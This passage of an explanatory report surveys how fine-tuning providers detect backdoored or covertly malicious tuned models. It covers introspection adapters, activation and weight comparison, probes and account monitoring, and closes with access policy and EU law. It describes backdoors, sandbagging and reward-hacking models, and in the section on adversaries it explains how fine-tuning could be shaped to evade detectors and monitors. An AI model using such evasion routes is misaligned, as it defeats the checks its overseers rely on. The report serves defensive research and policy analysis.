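Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could reliably reveal a behaviour when they ran it themselves but still not help the agent. The agent often used a good tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation. It followed false leads from noisy tools, and sometimes it saw the hidden behaviour but didn't recognise it as the answer. A provider should therefore test the whole agent before relying on it, because good results from separate tools may not carry over.

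More capable models haven't removed the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 as auditors of 114 models with planted behaviour and 103 clean ones. Both auditors could run each model and inspect its weights. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 96 of the clean models and flagged only 2, but it also cleared 47 of the altered ones. GPT-6 Astra detected more of the altered models but reached no verdict on 102 of the 103 clean ones. If a provider relied on it to approve releases, nearly every honest customer would have to wait for someone else to decide. Neither auditor had the original model for comparison, but a fine-tuning provider always does.

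## Detecting harmful training from a model's internals

Everything a model learns from a customer's training is stored in its weights, even if no test question reveals it. The provider has both the base model and the tuned model, so it can look for hidden behaviour by comparing their internals. It can compare their weights, which stay the same from one request to the next, or their activations, the numbers each layer calculates while the model processes a particular text. To check the clinic's model, the provider could examine only the adapter, or run the same doctor's notes through both models and measure how their activations differ.

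Researchers can't tell what a model will do by inspecting its internal numbers directly, so they have tried to turn those numbers into a score or into a description of what the model has learned.

### Training a model to describe itself

The simplest way to look for a hidden behaviour is to ask the tuned model what it has learned, since the same weights produce both the behaviour and the model's answers about itself. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested this on versions of Llama 3.3 70B with planted behaviours and concluded that plain self-reports are often too error-prone for real audits.

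*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) showed that training can improve these reports. The researchers first made about 600 tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks. If the base model has weights W, version i has weights W + Dᵢ. They then trained one further adapter, R, so that a model with weights W + Dᵢ + R would answer general questions about its habits by describing behaviour i. Only R changed during this training. Because the same R had to work for every version, it had to use Dᵢ rather than store a single answer. In a second stage, they applied R to versions they had held back and used direct preference optimisation to make accurate reports more likely than invented ones.

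An agent equipped with the adapter succeeded in 59% of audits of the 56 AuditBench models, which had learned to deny their hidden behaviours. The success rate was 53% with the next best tool and 44% with the best earlier tool that used a model's internals. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

The researchers also made nine models by covert malicious fine-tuning, a method not represented in the adapter's own training. They asked each model a fixed set of questions with the adapter attached, and a second language model condensed the answers into five candidate behaviours. At least one candidate was correct in 57.8% of runs, and seven of the nine models were identified in at least one of their five runs. The correct candidates described the model's compliance with harmful requests, but not how the training was disguised.

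These results don't include a false positive rate for harmless jobs. The summary always lists five candidates, so the clinic's model would get five too. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the false positive rate is high because the adapter tends to attribute behaviours from its training set to models that have none of them. In a test on two models that deliberately underperformed, 33.0% of the answers mentioned this kind of behaviour, but so did 15.8% of the answers for AuditBench models that didn't underperform. The researchers had no harmless 70B model as a control.

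Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, independently tested introspection adapters on eight tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, one of them a control with no hidden behaviour. The share of answers that described the right behaviour ranged from zero to 100%, depending on the behaviour and the training settings. Where the adapter failed completely, more than 95% of the answers described a behaviour the model didn't have.

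Their alternative also uses the customer's training file, which the provider already holds. It runs up to 500 training examples and the same number of ordinary prompts through the tuned model. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction that represents what the model learned from the training. The method then trains a small adapter that keeps this direction active while the model answers questions about itself. An extra loss term keeps the model describing the behaviour in plain English, because it might otherwise start to act out the behaviour. The method produced some correct reports for all seven hidden behaviours and roughly halved the rate of invented reports. However, the provider has to train a new adapter for every job, whereas one introspection adapter serves every job on the same base model.

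Some of the original method's failures may come from memorisation. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found that an introspection adapter could memorise its known models within 300 training steps. They created extra training examples by averaging the weights of two known models, which produces a model with some of each one's behaviour. This raised the rate of correct reports on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points.

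### Comparing activations

Activation comparison doesn't rely on the model's reports about itself. *CANARY* (Parekh, June 2026) describes a method that runs 10 to 30 ordinary prompts from the customer's field through the base model and the tuned model, then subtracts the base model's activations at a middle layer from the tuned model's. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into separate features, to remove the features that mostly reflect style, such as punctuation and formatting. The tuned model's score is the squared size of what remains, averaged over the prompts.

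Parekh mainly tested CANARY on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, trained on medical advice, 1% to 20% of which was harmful. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a harmful model gets a higher score than a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. CANARY's AUROC was 1.000 at every share of harmful data. A comparison method that looked for harm in the model's generated text found nothing until the share reached 7.5%. Training on a harmless legal persona or on random text gave an AUROC of about 0.5, so CANARY was not simply detecting that the model had changed.

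Parekh flags a model if its score is more than two standard deviations above the average for harmless models. If the scores follow a bell curve, this would wrongly flag fewer than 2.5% of harmless models. In the earlier example of 10,000 jobs, that could still mean nearly 250 false alarms. The average also has to come from harmless jobs like the customer's, so a provider with customers in many fields would need a large collection of them.

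The autoencoder may matter less for detection than it appears. In a related test of how well each method picked out harmful prompts, CANARY scored 0.96, the same as the KL divergence between the two models' output probabilities, which is simpler to calculate.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) uses activations to identify topics that deserve a closer look. It trains a reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, the reference model learns the suspect model's everyday behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. It then runs a much more varied set of prompts through both models and ranks the prompts by how far the activations differ.

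One test model had a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Prompts that met this condition differed from ordinary ones by about 204 standard deviations, and prompts that nearly met it differed by about 4. The near misses are useful because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger is more likely to include a related prompt than the exact one. The result is a ranked list of subjects, so the provider would still have to decide how large a difference justifies withholding a model.

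### Comparing weights

The third approach doesn't run the model at all. In October 2026, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, introduced TRACE, which compares a customer's weight change with changes from training of a known kind. The provider first tunes copies of the base model on harmful answers, on refusals and on harmless tasks. The average change from the harmful training is μ_C. The average from the other two kinds, weighted equally, is μ_N. For a new job with weight change ΔW, TRACE finds the non-negative numbers c and n that make the best fit in

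ΔW ≈ cμ_C + nμ_N

and calculates the score

s = c / (c + n)

For example, if the best fit is c = 0.2 and n = 0.6, the score is 0.25. The score measures how closely the change resembles harmful training, not what share of the examples are harmful.

Bao and colleagues tested TRACE on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained 190 versions of each, varying the share of harmful examples in the training data from zero to 100%, and the scores rose almost perfectly in step with that share. In a stricter test, they trained pairs of models on the same harmful requests, one with answers that complied and the other with refusals. TRACE separated the two with an AUROC of 0.988, so it was measuring what the model had learned to do with harmful requests, not just their presence in the training data.

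Bao and colleagues compared TRACE with five other methods in four settings, and none of the five scored above 0.75 in any setting. CANARY, one of the five, scored between 0.66 and 0.73. They had to rebuild it from its description because no official code was available, so their version may differ from Parekh's. Even so, the near-perfect results on a very small model did not carry over to this test.

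The next table shows how well three of the methods distinguished models whose training data included a small share of harmful examples from models trained only on harmless ones. Each figure is an AUROC averaged over the four base models.

| Harmful share of the training data | TRACE | CANARY, rebuilt | Size of the weight change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.718 | 0.548 | 0.500 |
| 2% | 0.843 | 0.573 | 0.513 |
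| 5% | 0.995 | 0.650 | 0.605 |
| 10% | 1.000 | 0.768 | 0.665 |

The main experiments used files of 100 examples, so a 1% harmful share was a single example. With files of 10,000 varied examples, the scores still rose with the harmful share on both models tested, and the researchers did not have to rebuild the references.

However, an AUROC of 1.000 doesn't establish a false positive rate. These comparisons used ten harmless models for each base model, far too few to confirm a rate as low as the 1 in 1,800 calculated in the previous section. The harmless models were also trained on public datasets of conversation, mathematics and code, which are less varied than the data customers submit to a provider.

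TRACE fails on kinds of harm that its reference models don't cover. On backdoored models, its AUROC was 0.232, worse than guessing, because it usually rated them as safer than clean models. Adding 24 backdoored reference models for each base model raised the AUROC to 0.721, but with only eight it was still about 0.35. The extra reference models also made TRACE slightly worse at recognising ordinary harmful training in two of the four original settings.

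### Language models that read weights

In November 2026, two studies tested whether a frontier language model could do the comparison itself. In Bulut's study, GPT-6 Astra caught 40 of 47 backdoored models from a one-page summary of the weight changes and a brief stating the training's purpose. A script calculates the summary, which lists the tokens that the training affected most, without running any text through the model.

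GPT-6 Astra described the hidden change correctly in all 40 cases and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%). It flagged only 1 of the 47 cases in which the brief permitted the change. A fine-tuning service could ask each customer for such a brief and compare the model's changes with it. This would require the brief to be honest, which Bulut assumes.

A short script that applied a fixed rule to the same page also caught 40 of the 47, but wrongly flagged 26 of the 320 clean models. Bulut had designed the page around one kind of backdoor. GPT-6 Astra flagged only two of 16 models whose harmful behaviours another language model had proposed.

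The other study, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), gave the language model less help. In this three-day project at the Alan Turing Institute, GPT-6 Astra read raw weights as plain text, without running code. In each trial it saw two models or two adapters and had to choose the bad one, so guessing would be right half the time.

| What GPT-6 Astra had to find | Correct choices |
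|---|---|
| Small model poisoned throughout its original training | 10 of 10 |
| Small model poisoned by further training afterwards | 7 of 10 |
| Adapter with a malicious persona | 23 of 32 |
| Adapter with a backdoor | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two levels of reasoning effort |

The first result is the best but the least relevant to fine-tuning, because the clean and poisoned models were trained separately from the start and differed throughout. The second case is closer to a customer's fine-tuning job, but random guessing would get at least 7 out of 10 right about 17% of the time. The result for malicious personas is better than chance, although all 32 trials used the same four adapters.

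GPT-6 Astra never identified a trigger or described what a bad model did. For the model poisoned afterwards, it usually concluded, wrongly, that the training had taught the model to stop writing early.

### Flags and descriptions

A score from CANARY or TRACE can justify holding a job back, but it gives the reviewer little idea of what to test and gives an honest customer nothing specific to answer. A description is more useful because a reviewer can check it. If an introspection adapter produced the claim that the clinic's model plays down drug side effects, a reviewer could test this by asking both the base and tuned models 50 questions about side effects.

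This makes invented descriptions less damaging than they first seem. A provider could pass the descriptions to an auditing agent as leads and act only on those the agent confirmed. But a model could still be harmful if the agent failed to confirm a description, because the behaviour might depend on a condition the agent hadn't tried. Investigating five invented leads for every harmless job would also make each audit much more expensive.

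A correct description can also leave out the most important part. Shenoy and colleagues applied their adapter to a model that had learned 52 ways of exploiting the scoring system used in its training. The model described 16 of them, compared with 2 without the adapter, but never mentioned their shared aim of getting high scores. A provider reading this description would learn of several odd habits but might not suspect a common purpose.

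### From the experiments to a commercial service

The experiments differ from a commercial service in the size of the models, the kind of training and the preparation they allow.

| Method | Largest base model tested | Models to prepare for each base model | Results on adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection adapters | 70 billion parameters | Hundreds with known behaviours | Learned from and tested on adapters |
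| CANARY | 2 billion | Harmless models, to set the threshold | AUROC of 0.82 to 0.86 with a very small adapter |
| TRACE | 32 billion | About 4 to 8 of each known kind | About as good as on full fine-tuning |
| Bulut's summary of weight changes | 1 billion | About 50 harmless models | Flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters |

Google and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of the Gemini and GPT models that customers can tune, so it is unclear how far beyond the tested sizes these methods would need to work. Introspection adapters seem to work better on larger models. Across Qwen3 models, the share of correct reports on behaviours similar to those in the training set rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Parekh expects CANARY to work on models with 70 billion parameters or more but hasn't tested it on them.

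Adapters are a more immediate problem because most hosted services use them. Bulut's summary relied heavily on a part of the model that the tested adapters left unchanged. The backdoors were still there, since the same reviewer caught 41 of the 48 when it could see how the models' outputs differed. A provider should therefore test a detector on the kind of adapter it sells, because results from full fine-tuning may not carry over.

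The provider would also have to repeat the preparation for every base model. Making hundreds of tuned versions of each would be expensive, though applying the resulting introspection adapter to each customer's job takes little compute.

The choice of known examples affects the results. When Shenoy and colleagues added models with harmless personas to the training set, the rate of correct reports on misaligned AuditBench models fell from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that training on many harmless models made the adapter less likely to report harm. A provider needs harmless examples to keep false alarms down, so it may have to accept weaker detection. More variety among the known behaviours helps at first, but in tests on a 14-billion-parameter model the benefit on AuditBench levelled off after five categories.

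None of the three main approaches covers every training method. Bao and colleagues, for instance, tested only supervised fine-tuning and left reinforcement learning and multi-stage training to later work. When a customer tunes an already tuned model, which is a form of multi-stage training, the provider should measure the change from the original base model, as with a drift penalty.

### An adversary who knows the detector

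*Symmetry Defeats Auditing* (2026) shows that an attacker who controls a model's weights can make introspection adapters largely ineffective without changing how the model behaves. A customer of a fine-tuning service doesn't control the weights, so the provider has an advantage over a company checking a model from an outside supplier. But the customer still chooses the data and some of the settings, and could look for a combination that gives a harmful model a low score.

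Few studies have tested whether detection still works when an adversary tries to evade it. Parekh tried two ways of disguising harmful training, and CANARY's AUROC stayed at 0.95 or above, although only on the smallest model. Haselhorst and colleagues considered an adversary who knows their method and trains the model to resemble the clean one internally. In their experiments, the adversary couldn't hide the signal without weakening the hidden behaviour, even with control of the whole training process, which a customer doesn't have. Both studies tested only a few countermeasures, and a determined adversary may find others.

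If the base model's weights are public, as with Llama or Gemma, an adversary could build a similar detector and revise the training data until the fine-tuned model passed. If only the provider has the weights, keeping the detector secret and limiting resubmissions can help, as they do with data screening. Even then, a hidden behaviour may escape every check before release. Once the model is in use, the provider can also examine the activations that real requests produce, including any requests that contain the trigger.

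## Monitoring a tuned model in use

Before release, a provider must guess which requests might trigger a hidden behaviour. Once the tuned model is in service, anyone who wants the behaviour must send those requests through the provider's servers. The provider can block them, look for patterns across the customer's account, and suspend the customer or withdraw the model. How well this works depends on how accurate the provider's monitors are and what the provider has promised customers about their data.

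### Filters on requests and answers

Microsoft checks requests and answers in real time for both tuned and base models, and filters out content above a threshold that the customer can adjust. It does not store requests or answers for this filtering.

OpenAI describes a more gradual process for GPT-5. It sorts requests by risk. If an organisation repeatedly reaches a high level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. OpenAI may also hold back a suspicious user's answer while it runs further checks, and withhold it if it fails. At present, it may restrict or block users over suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. OpenAI's guide refers developers to a separate page for fine-tuning safety, so these steps may not all apply to tuned models.

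### Patterns across an account

A single request often doesn't show what someone is doing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either conversation might be innocent, but together they could indicate a planned attack.

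Counting flags across many requests from an account also makes an imperfect monitor more useful. Suppose a monitor catches 97% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless ones. A harmless account that sends 1,000 requests would get about 4 flags, and if the errors are independent, fewer than one such account in a thousand would get 12 or more. An account with 20 harmful requests among its 1,000 would get about 23 flags, so a limit of 12 would separate the two kinds of account almost perfectly.

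The same 12-flag limit would miss someone who made only two harmful requests and got about 6 flags, so a provider also needs a rule for acting on a single request if it is severe enough. Errors can cluster, as they do in data screening, so a psychiatric clinic could reach the limit without misusing the model.

Microsoft's abuse monitoring uses algorithms to look for recurring content or behaviour that suggests misuse. Microsoft may then select a sample of a customer's requests and answers for review. An AI model reviews the sample by default, and authorised employees review it if necessary. According to Microsoft, these employees can confirm or correct the original classification.

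Automatic enforcement can leave a customer unsure what happened. In May 2026, a user on Microsoft's forum asked about an error message that mentioned unusual behaviour. Varshney (2026), a moderator for Microsoft, replied that the abuse detection system had temporarily blocked the user's Azure OpenAI resource as a deliberate safety measure. It is unclear from the exchange whether the block was justified.

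### What a provider may keep and read

To find a pattern across weeks, a provider needs a record of past requests. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these can include requests, answers and classifier results. Approved customers can have their content left out of the logs through Zero Data Retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring.

Zero Data Retention covers the main interfaces for using a model but not the one for fine-tuning jobs. OpenAI stores fine-tuning data until the customer deletes it. It could therefore have the clinic's training file but none of the tuned model's later conversations. Microsoft's customers can also delete their training data at any time. A provider that began to suspect a tuned model six months after approving it might have neither the training file nor the conversations.

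Microsoft offers a similar exemption, called modified abuse monitoring. It does not store approved customers' content for human review or have people review it. Automated systems may still examine requests and answers as they pass through. If these systems detect severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can restrict the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review. Even without the exemption, reviewers can open only content that the system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern, and they need a manager's approval.

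In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both concluded that monitoring one interaction at a time was no longer enough for their strongest models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for these models, with a temporary exception for some business customers. Anthropic's reason is that some misuse becomes detectable only across many requests. That reason also applies to tuned models, although customers can't fine-tune the models covered here.

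OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across a customer's interactions, while the content stays in storage the customer controls or under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff learn the category and severity of an alert but can't read the conversations behind it. A customer who disputes an alert can choose to share those conversations.

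Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system that the company is developing. Automated monitoring covers a rolling window of traffic stored in the customer's cloud account, and alerts go to the customer's staff for review. This suits a bank where an employee misuses a model or a password is stolen. It would work poorly against covert malicious fine-tuning, because the customer who trained the model to do harm would also review the alerts. In that case, the provider needs to receive at least some of the alerts and be able to act on them without the customer's agreement.

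For severe risks, OpenAI can also make a model ineligible for a customer's privacy arrangement, then keep and read the content that its classifiers flag. It must first notify the customer in writing, which gives a hostile customer time to stop.

### Three kinds of monitor

The provider also has to decide what should flag harmful exchanges. One option is a separate model, unaltered by the customer, that checks whether the request and the answer are harmful. The customer's training can't affect this model's decisions, but the separate model also lacks what the tuned model has learned, so it may fail to interpret an exchange that the tuned model can interpret.

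A provider could instead ask the tuned model to judge the requests it receives. The tuned model has the relevant knowledge, but the customer chose the data that changed the weights behind both its answers and its verdicts. A customer who trained the model to help with fraud could also train it to classify such requests as safe. Fine-tuning can also damage the model's judgement by accident. The clinic's model might respond to a request for a safety verdict with a referral letter, or its verdicts might have become more permissive as its refusals weakened. The provider's test of the base model as a judge does not apply to the tuned model.

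The third option is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. As the tuned model processes a request, a chosen layer produces a list of numbers h. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The probe learns the vector w and the number b from labelled examples, and both then stay fixed. A provider could, for example, block requests with p above 0.9 and send those between 0.5 and 0.9 for review. The calculation takes much less compute than running a second language model, and the probe can finish it before the tuned model starts to answer.

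The customer has less influence over a probe than over the tuned model's own verdict, because the provider sets w and b and the customer never sees them. But h still comes from a model the customer has altered. *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, a 2025 study of how probes fail, notes that probes can approach the accuracy of larger monitors with a small fraction of the compute, but that earlier research has trained models to evade some monitors of this kind.

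### A benchmark with harmless and harmful models

In August 2025, Youstra and colleagues compared all three monitors in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*. They built a benchmark from adapter-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B. Six versions had harmless purposes, including general conversation, questions about proteins and imitation of a stronger model's answers. Another 57 harmless versions each covered one subject from a general knowledge test. Seven harmful versions had undergone covert malicious fine-tuning, each with a different kind of disguise.

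The separate monitor was a Claude model from October 2024. The researchers told both this monitor and the tuned models, when they acted as their own judges, to watch for disguised content, and gave them some examples of it. They also trained a single probe on activations from several harmless and harmful models, using four of the seven disguises. Of the three held out for testing, two resembled disguises the probe had seen and one was of a new type.

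The table gives each monitor's accuracy range. For the harmful models, accuracy is the detection rate, because every test request was harmful.

| Monitor | Harmless models | Harmful models, four disguises used to train the probe | Harmful models, three held-out disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 65.9–99.8% | 0% | 0–0.2% |
| Separate Claude model | 83.0–99.7% | 45.8–100% | 80.7–100% |
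| Tuned model judging itself | 86.0–99.9% | 87.4–99.9% | 88.5–99.7% |
| Probe | 99.6–100% | 100% | 96.8–99.5% |

Youstra and colleagues report over 99% detection accuracy for the probe. It averaged 99.4% across all seven disguises, but 98.5% across the three held out from training. The held-out figure better indicates how the probe would handle a disguise the provider hasn't seen. Its lowest result, 96.8%, was on a disguise that resembled its training examples, while it caught 99.5% of requests using the new type.

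The probe was wrong on 0% to 0.4% of the test cases from each harmless dataset, compared with up to 14% for the tuned models and 17% for Claude. The results table doesn't separate false positives from misses, and some of these errors may have been misses because the benchmark's design includes openly harmful requests to harmless models. If at least half the requests were harmless, the probe's false positive rate was no higher than 0.8% on any dataset.

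Acting as their own judges, the tuned models caught 96.4% of the disguised requests on average, compared with 89.5% for Claude, which had not learned to understand the disguises as they had. But the training in this benchmark was not designed to corrupt the models' judgement. A customer who tried to do so could lower their detection rate considerably, but the customer's training would not change Claude's weights.

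The probe needed varied training examples. When the researchers trained it only on openly harmful requests, it did poorly on disguised ones, but adding even one type of disguise improved it greatly. They then removed the direction in the activations that the probe relied on, and a new probe could still identify harmful requests. By repeating this, they found at least 100 independent directions that worked. A model's representation of harm is therefore spread out, and a single probe could miss part of it.

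### What the test left out

Youstra and colleagues did not test the probe against adversaries who adapt to it, and they left the class of covert attack published by Davies and colleagues for later work. *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs*, a later version of the Davies study, concludes that judging items one at a time has fundamental limits and recommends research on defences that consider many items together. The 99% figure therefore applies to one family of attacks and can't be used as a detection rate for covert malicious fine-tuning in general.

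The result is also harder to interpret because the benchmark tested harmful models only with harmful requests, as the researchers did not define what harmless use of such a model would look like. A probe could therefore score well by recognising that a model had learned a disguise, even if it couldn't tell a harmful request from a harmless one. Such a probe would still help a provider find suspicious models, but it might flag every request from a legitimate customer whose model had learned something unusual.

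A probe trained to detect sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability, can learn to detect fine-tuning instead. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (November 2026) examined a probe trained to distinguish a sandbagging adapter from the base model. It did so perfectly, but it also flagged at least 99% of examples from two harmless adapters. A second probe, trained to distinguish the sandbagging adapter from a similar harmless one, worked within a single training run. On three new pairs of adapters, however, its AUROC was 0.158, 0.128 and 0.489, all below the 0.5 expected by chance.

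The training data for Youstra and colleagues' probe included several harmless tuned models, so the probe can't have relied only on signs that a model had been fine-tuned. It also worked on models outside its training data. The sandbagging study concerns a different behaviour, but a provider should still test any probe on a wide range of harmless customer models before using it to block requests.

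Other work from 2026 supports using probes alongside text classifiers. In *Trojan-Speak*, Sel, He and colleagues (2026) found that text classifiers alone could not protect tuned models against deliberate misuse, and that adding probes made the defence substantially more robust. This independent result agrees with the 2025 benchmark, though it is not a replication of it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites research in which probes detected deception and high-stakes conversations, often earlier and more efficiently than text classifiers. Microsoft and OpenAI say they monitor with classifiers and human or automated review, so it isn't clear whether either uses probes on customers' tuned models.

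### Suspending a customer or withdrawing a model

A provider that confirms misuse can act against a user, an account or a model. If a developer assigns each user a stable code, OpenAI can block one person without blocking the rest of the organisation. That would help if a single employee misused the clinic's model, but the customer supplies the codes, so they offer little protection if the customer is the adversary. In that case, OpenAI can cut off the whole organisation. OpenAI currently can't unblock an individual code. However, its usage policies, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, let people appeal against enforcement they think is mistaken.

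Suspending an account also stops its harmless work. If the clinic's latest model had become unsafe by accident, withdrawing that model and returning to the previous one would be more proportionate. Microsoft's and OpenAI's monitoring documents describe restrictions on users, accounts and subscriptions, but no procedure for withdrawing a single tuned model after misuse. Both companies could clearly withdraw one, since they already remove tuned models when they retire a base model, and the customer has no copy of the weights.

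When a provider withdraws a tuned model, it also needs to find any other checkpoints from the same job that the customer can deploy, and any models the customer has trained from the result, and test or disable them. Before deleting anything, the provider should preserve the adapter, the training file and the flagged requests, because it will need them to work out why the original checks failed.

Speed matters because the model is already in use, and withdrawal can't take back answers that someone has already read. In the earlier example, the account with 20 harmful requests per 1,000 would reach the limit of 12 flags after about 515 requests. If the monitor only recorded flags, the model would have received about 10 harmful requests by then and might have answered all of them. If the monitor blocked each flagged request immediately, fewer than one of the 20 would get through on average, but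 it would also block about 4 harmless requests per 1,000.

Monitoring can also correct a mistaken approval. A confirmed case of misuse gives the provider an example of a job that passed its earlier checks, which it can use to improve those checks and re-examine similar jobs. The absence of flags is weaker evidence about whether the approval was right, because a tuned model may have a harmful ability that nobody has used yet, or the monitor may miss the same disguise that got the training file approved.

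## Who may fine-tune, and who is responsible for the result

A provider can also decide who may submit a fine-tuning job and which models they may train. These permission gates rely on what the provider knows about the customer, which disguised training data can't change, while data scans and audits look for evidence of harm in the job itself.

In the earlier example of 10,000 jobs, 10 of them malicious, the auditing agent missed about 4 malicious jobs. Suppose an identity check keeps out 5 of the malicious jobs and 500 harmless ones. The agent then misses about 2 malicious jobs, catches about 3, and flags about 95 harmless ones, so roughly one alarm in 35 is correct, down from one in 19. Vetting reduces the harm that gets through, but it gives the provider even less reason to reject a customer on a single alarm.

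### Four ways to limit access

An identity check establishes who is behind an account. In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued identity document before they could use some of its most advanced models. This makes a suspension harder to evade, because a banned customer can't simply open another account under a new name. But it doesn't show what the customer intends to do. A verified company may have a dishonest employee, and a clinic that accidentally weakens a model's refusals would pass any identity check.

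In an approved-customer programme, the provider chooses who gets access, as Microsoft did with fine-tuning for GPT-5. Microsoft has also limited access by past use. In February 2026, it announced that training on gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini would continue for current customers (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). According to the post, hundreds of customers were using tuned versions, few enough for a provider to learn something about each one's business. But small companies and independent researchers may struggle to get approval, however harmless their work.

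A provider can also restrict fine-tuning to older or smaller models, as Amazon does with Claude. In an April forum thread, *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026), a customer learned that OpenAI's documentation listed no GPT-5 model for tuning. Whatever the reason, such a limit caps what a successful adversary can gain, since a small fine-tuning job is unlikely to give an old model the abilities of a new one. But it also prevents honest customers from fine-tuning the best models, and older models may have weaker safety training.

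Finally, the provider's own staff can do the tuning. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, models it had built for US national security agencies, which refuse less often when they handle classified material. Staff who build a model for a customer can ask what it is for, and they see the data and the result. But they can't do this for every customer. In a 2024 announcement about custom models built with its researchers, OpenAI reported that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through its API.

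### OpenAI's closure of self-service fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning platform in three steps, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July, it stopped accepting them from organisations that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. On 6 January 2027, it will stop accepting new jobs from everyone else. Existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

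OpenAI planned to retire some base models before the last of these dates. Tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano were scheduled to stop working on 23 October 2026. The recommended replacement for GPT-4.1 nano was a GPT-5 model that customers couldn't tune, so they had to rely on prompting or move to another company.

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the reason OpenAI gave in an email to developers. Newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, the company wrote, and prompting is now cheaper and faster, so "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". The quoted explanation doesn't mention safety. Customers have guessed at other reasons. One suggested in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* that OpenAI wanted to save money, and another suggested in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning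 API and platform* that it was short of computing capacity.

The first two steps selected customers by their past use of fine-tuning, which is a poor substitute for vetting. An adversary who had trained a model before May and kept using it could still submit jobs, while an honest hospital that first tried fine-tuning in June could not. The closure also affects several of the experiments described earlier, including the tests of auditing agents, which used models tuned through OpenAI's API. After 6 January, outside researchers won't be able to repeat them on the self-service platform.

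### Access at the other providers

Microsoft, Amazon and Google still offer fine-tuning, on different terms.

| Provider | Models customers can tune | Main limits | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Active existing customers only, until 6 January 2027 | December 2026 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini families, GPT-5, some open models | GPT-4o for current customers, GPT-5 for selected ones | May 2026 |
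| Amazon | Nova, Llama 3, Claude 3 Haiku | Prompting only for newer Claude models | July 2026 |
| Google | Several Gemini 3 Flash models, up to 3.8 Flash, and some open models | No tuning announced for Gemini 4 | November 2026 |

Microsoft's limits depend on the customer and the model, while the limits shown for Amazon and Google depend only on the model. Microsoft committed to GPT-4o training only through the end of September 2026, so a customer who wants to repeat a job there should check that it is still possible.

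A customer whom one company turns away can apply to another or download an open model. Restricting who may fine-tune therefore protects the provider's own models much better than it protects the public. The restriction does the most good when the provider's model is clearly more capable than anything an adversary could fine-tune elsewhere.

### What a contract can settle

Once a provider accepts a fine-tuning job, someone must be responsible for what the tuned model does. The customer chooses the data and the purpose, while the provider runs the training and the checks, so neither fully controls the result.

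Terms of service typically make the customer responsible for its data and its use of the model, and let the provider enforce its usage policies. This is reasonable when a customer trains a model to do harm, because the customer knows its own purpose, but less so when the damage is accidental. The clinic can promise that it has the right to use its letters, but it can't foresee that training on them will weaken the model's refusals, and it can't examine the weights to find out. The provider can detect the damage more easily, even if the contract makes the customer responsible for it.

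The customer also depends on the provider to keep the base model running. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, but says it may act faster over safety or compliance concerns. If OpenAI found a serious fault in a base model, every customer with a tuned version might have to replace it at short notice. The clinic would need another way to write its letters in the meantime.

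A contract between companies doesn't settle what they owe anyone else. A patient could be harmed because the model left a drug allergy out of a referral letter, but that patient never agreed to the terms of service. Any claim would depend on liability law, which is separate from the EU's rules on AI models.

### When a customer becomes a provider in EU law

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places duties on "providers". It defines a model's provider, here called the legal provider, as whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. OpenAI is the legal provider of GPT-4.1, but a customer that modifies the model might also become a legal provider of the modified version.

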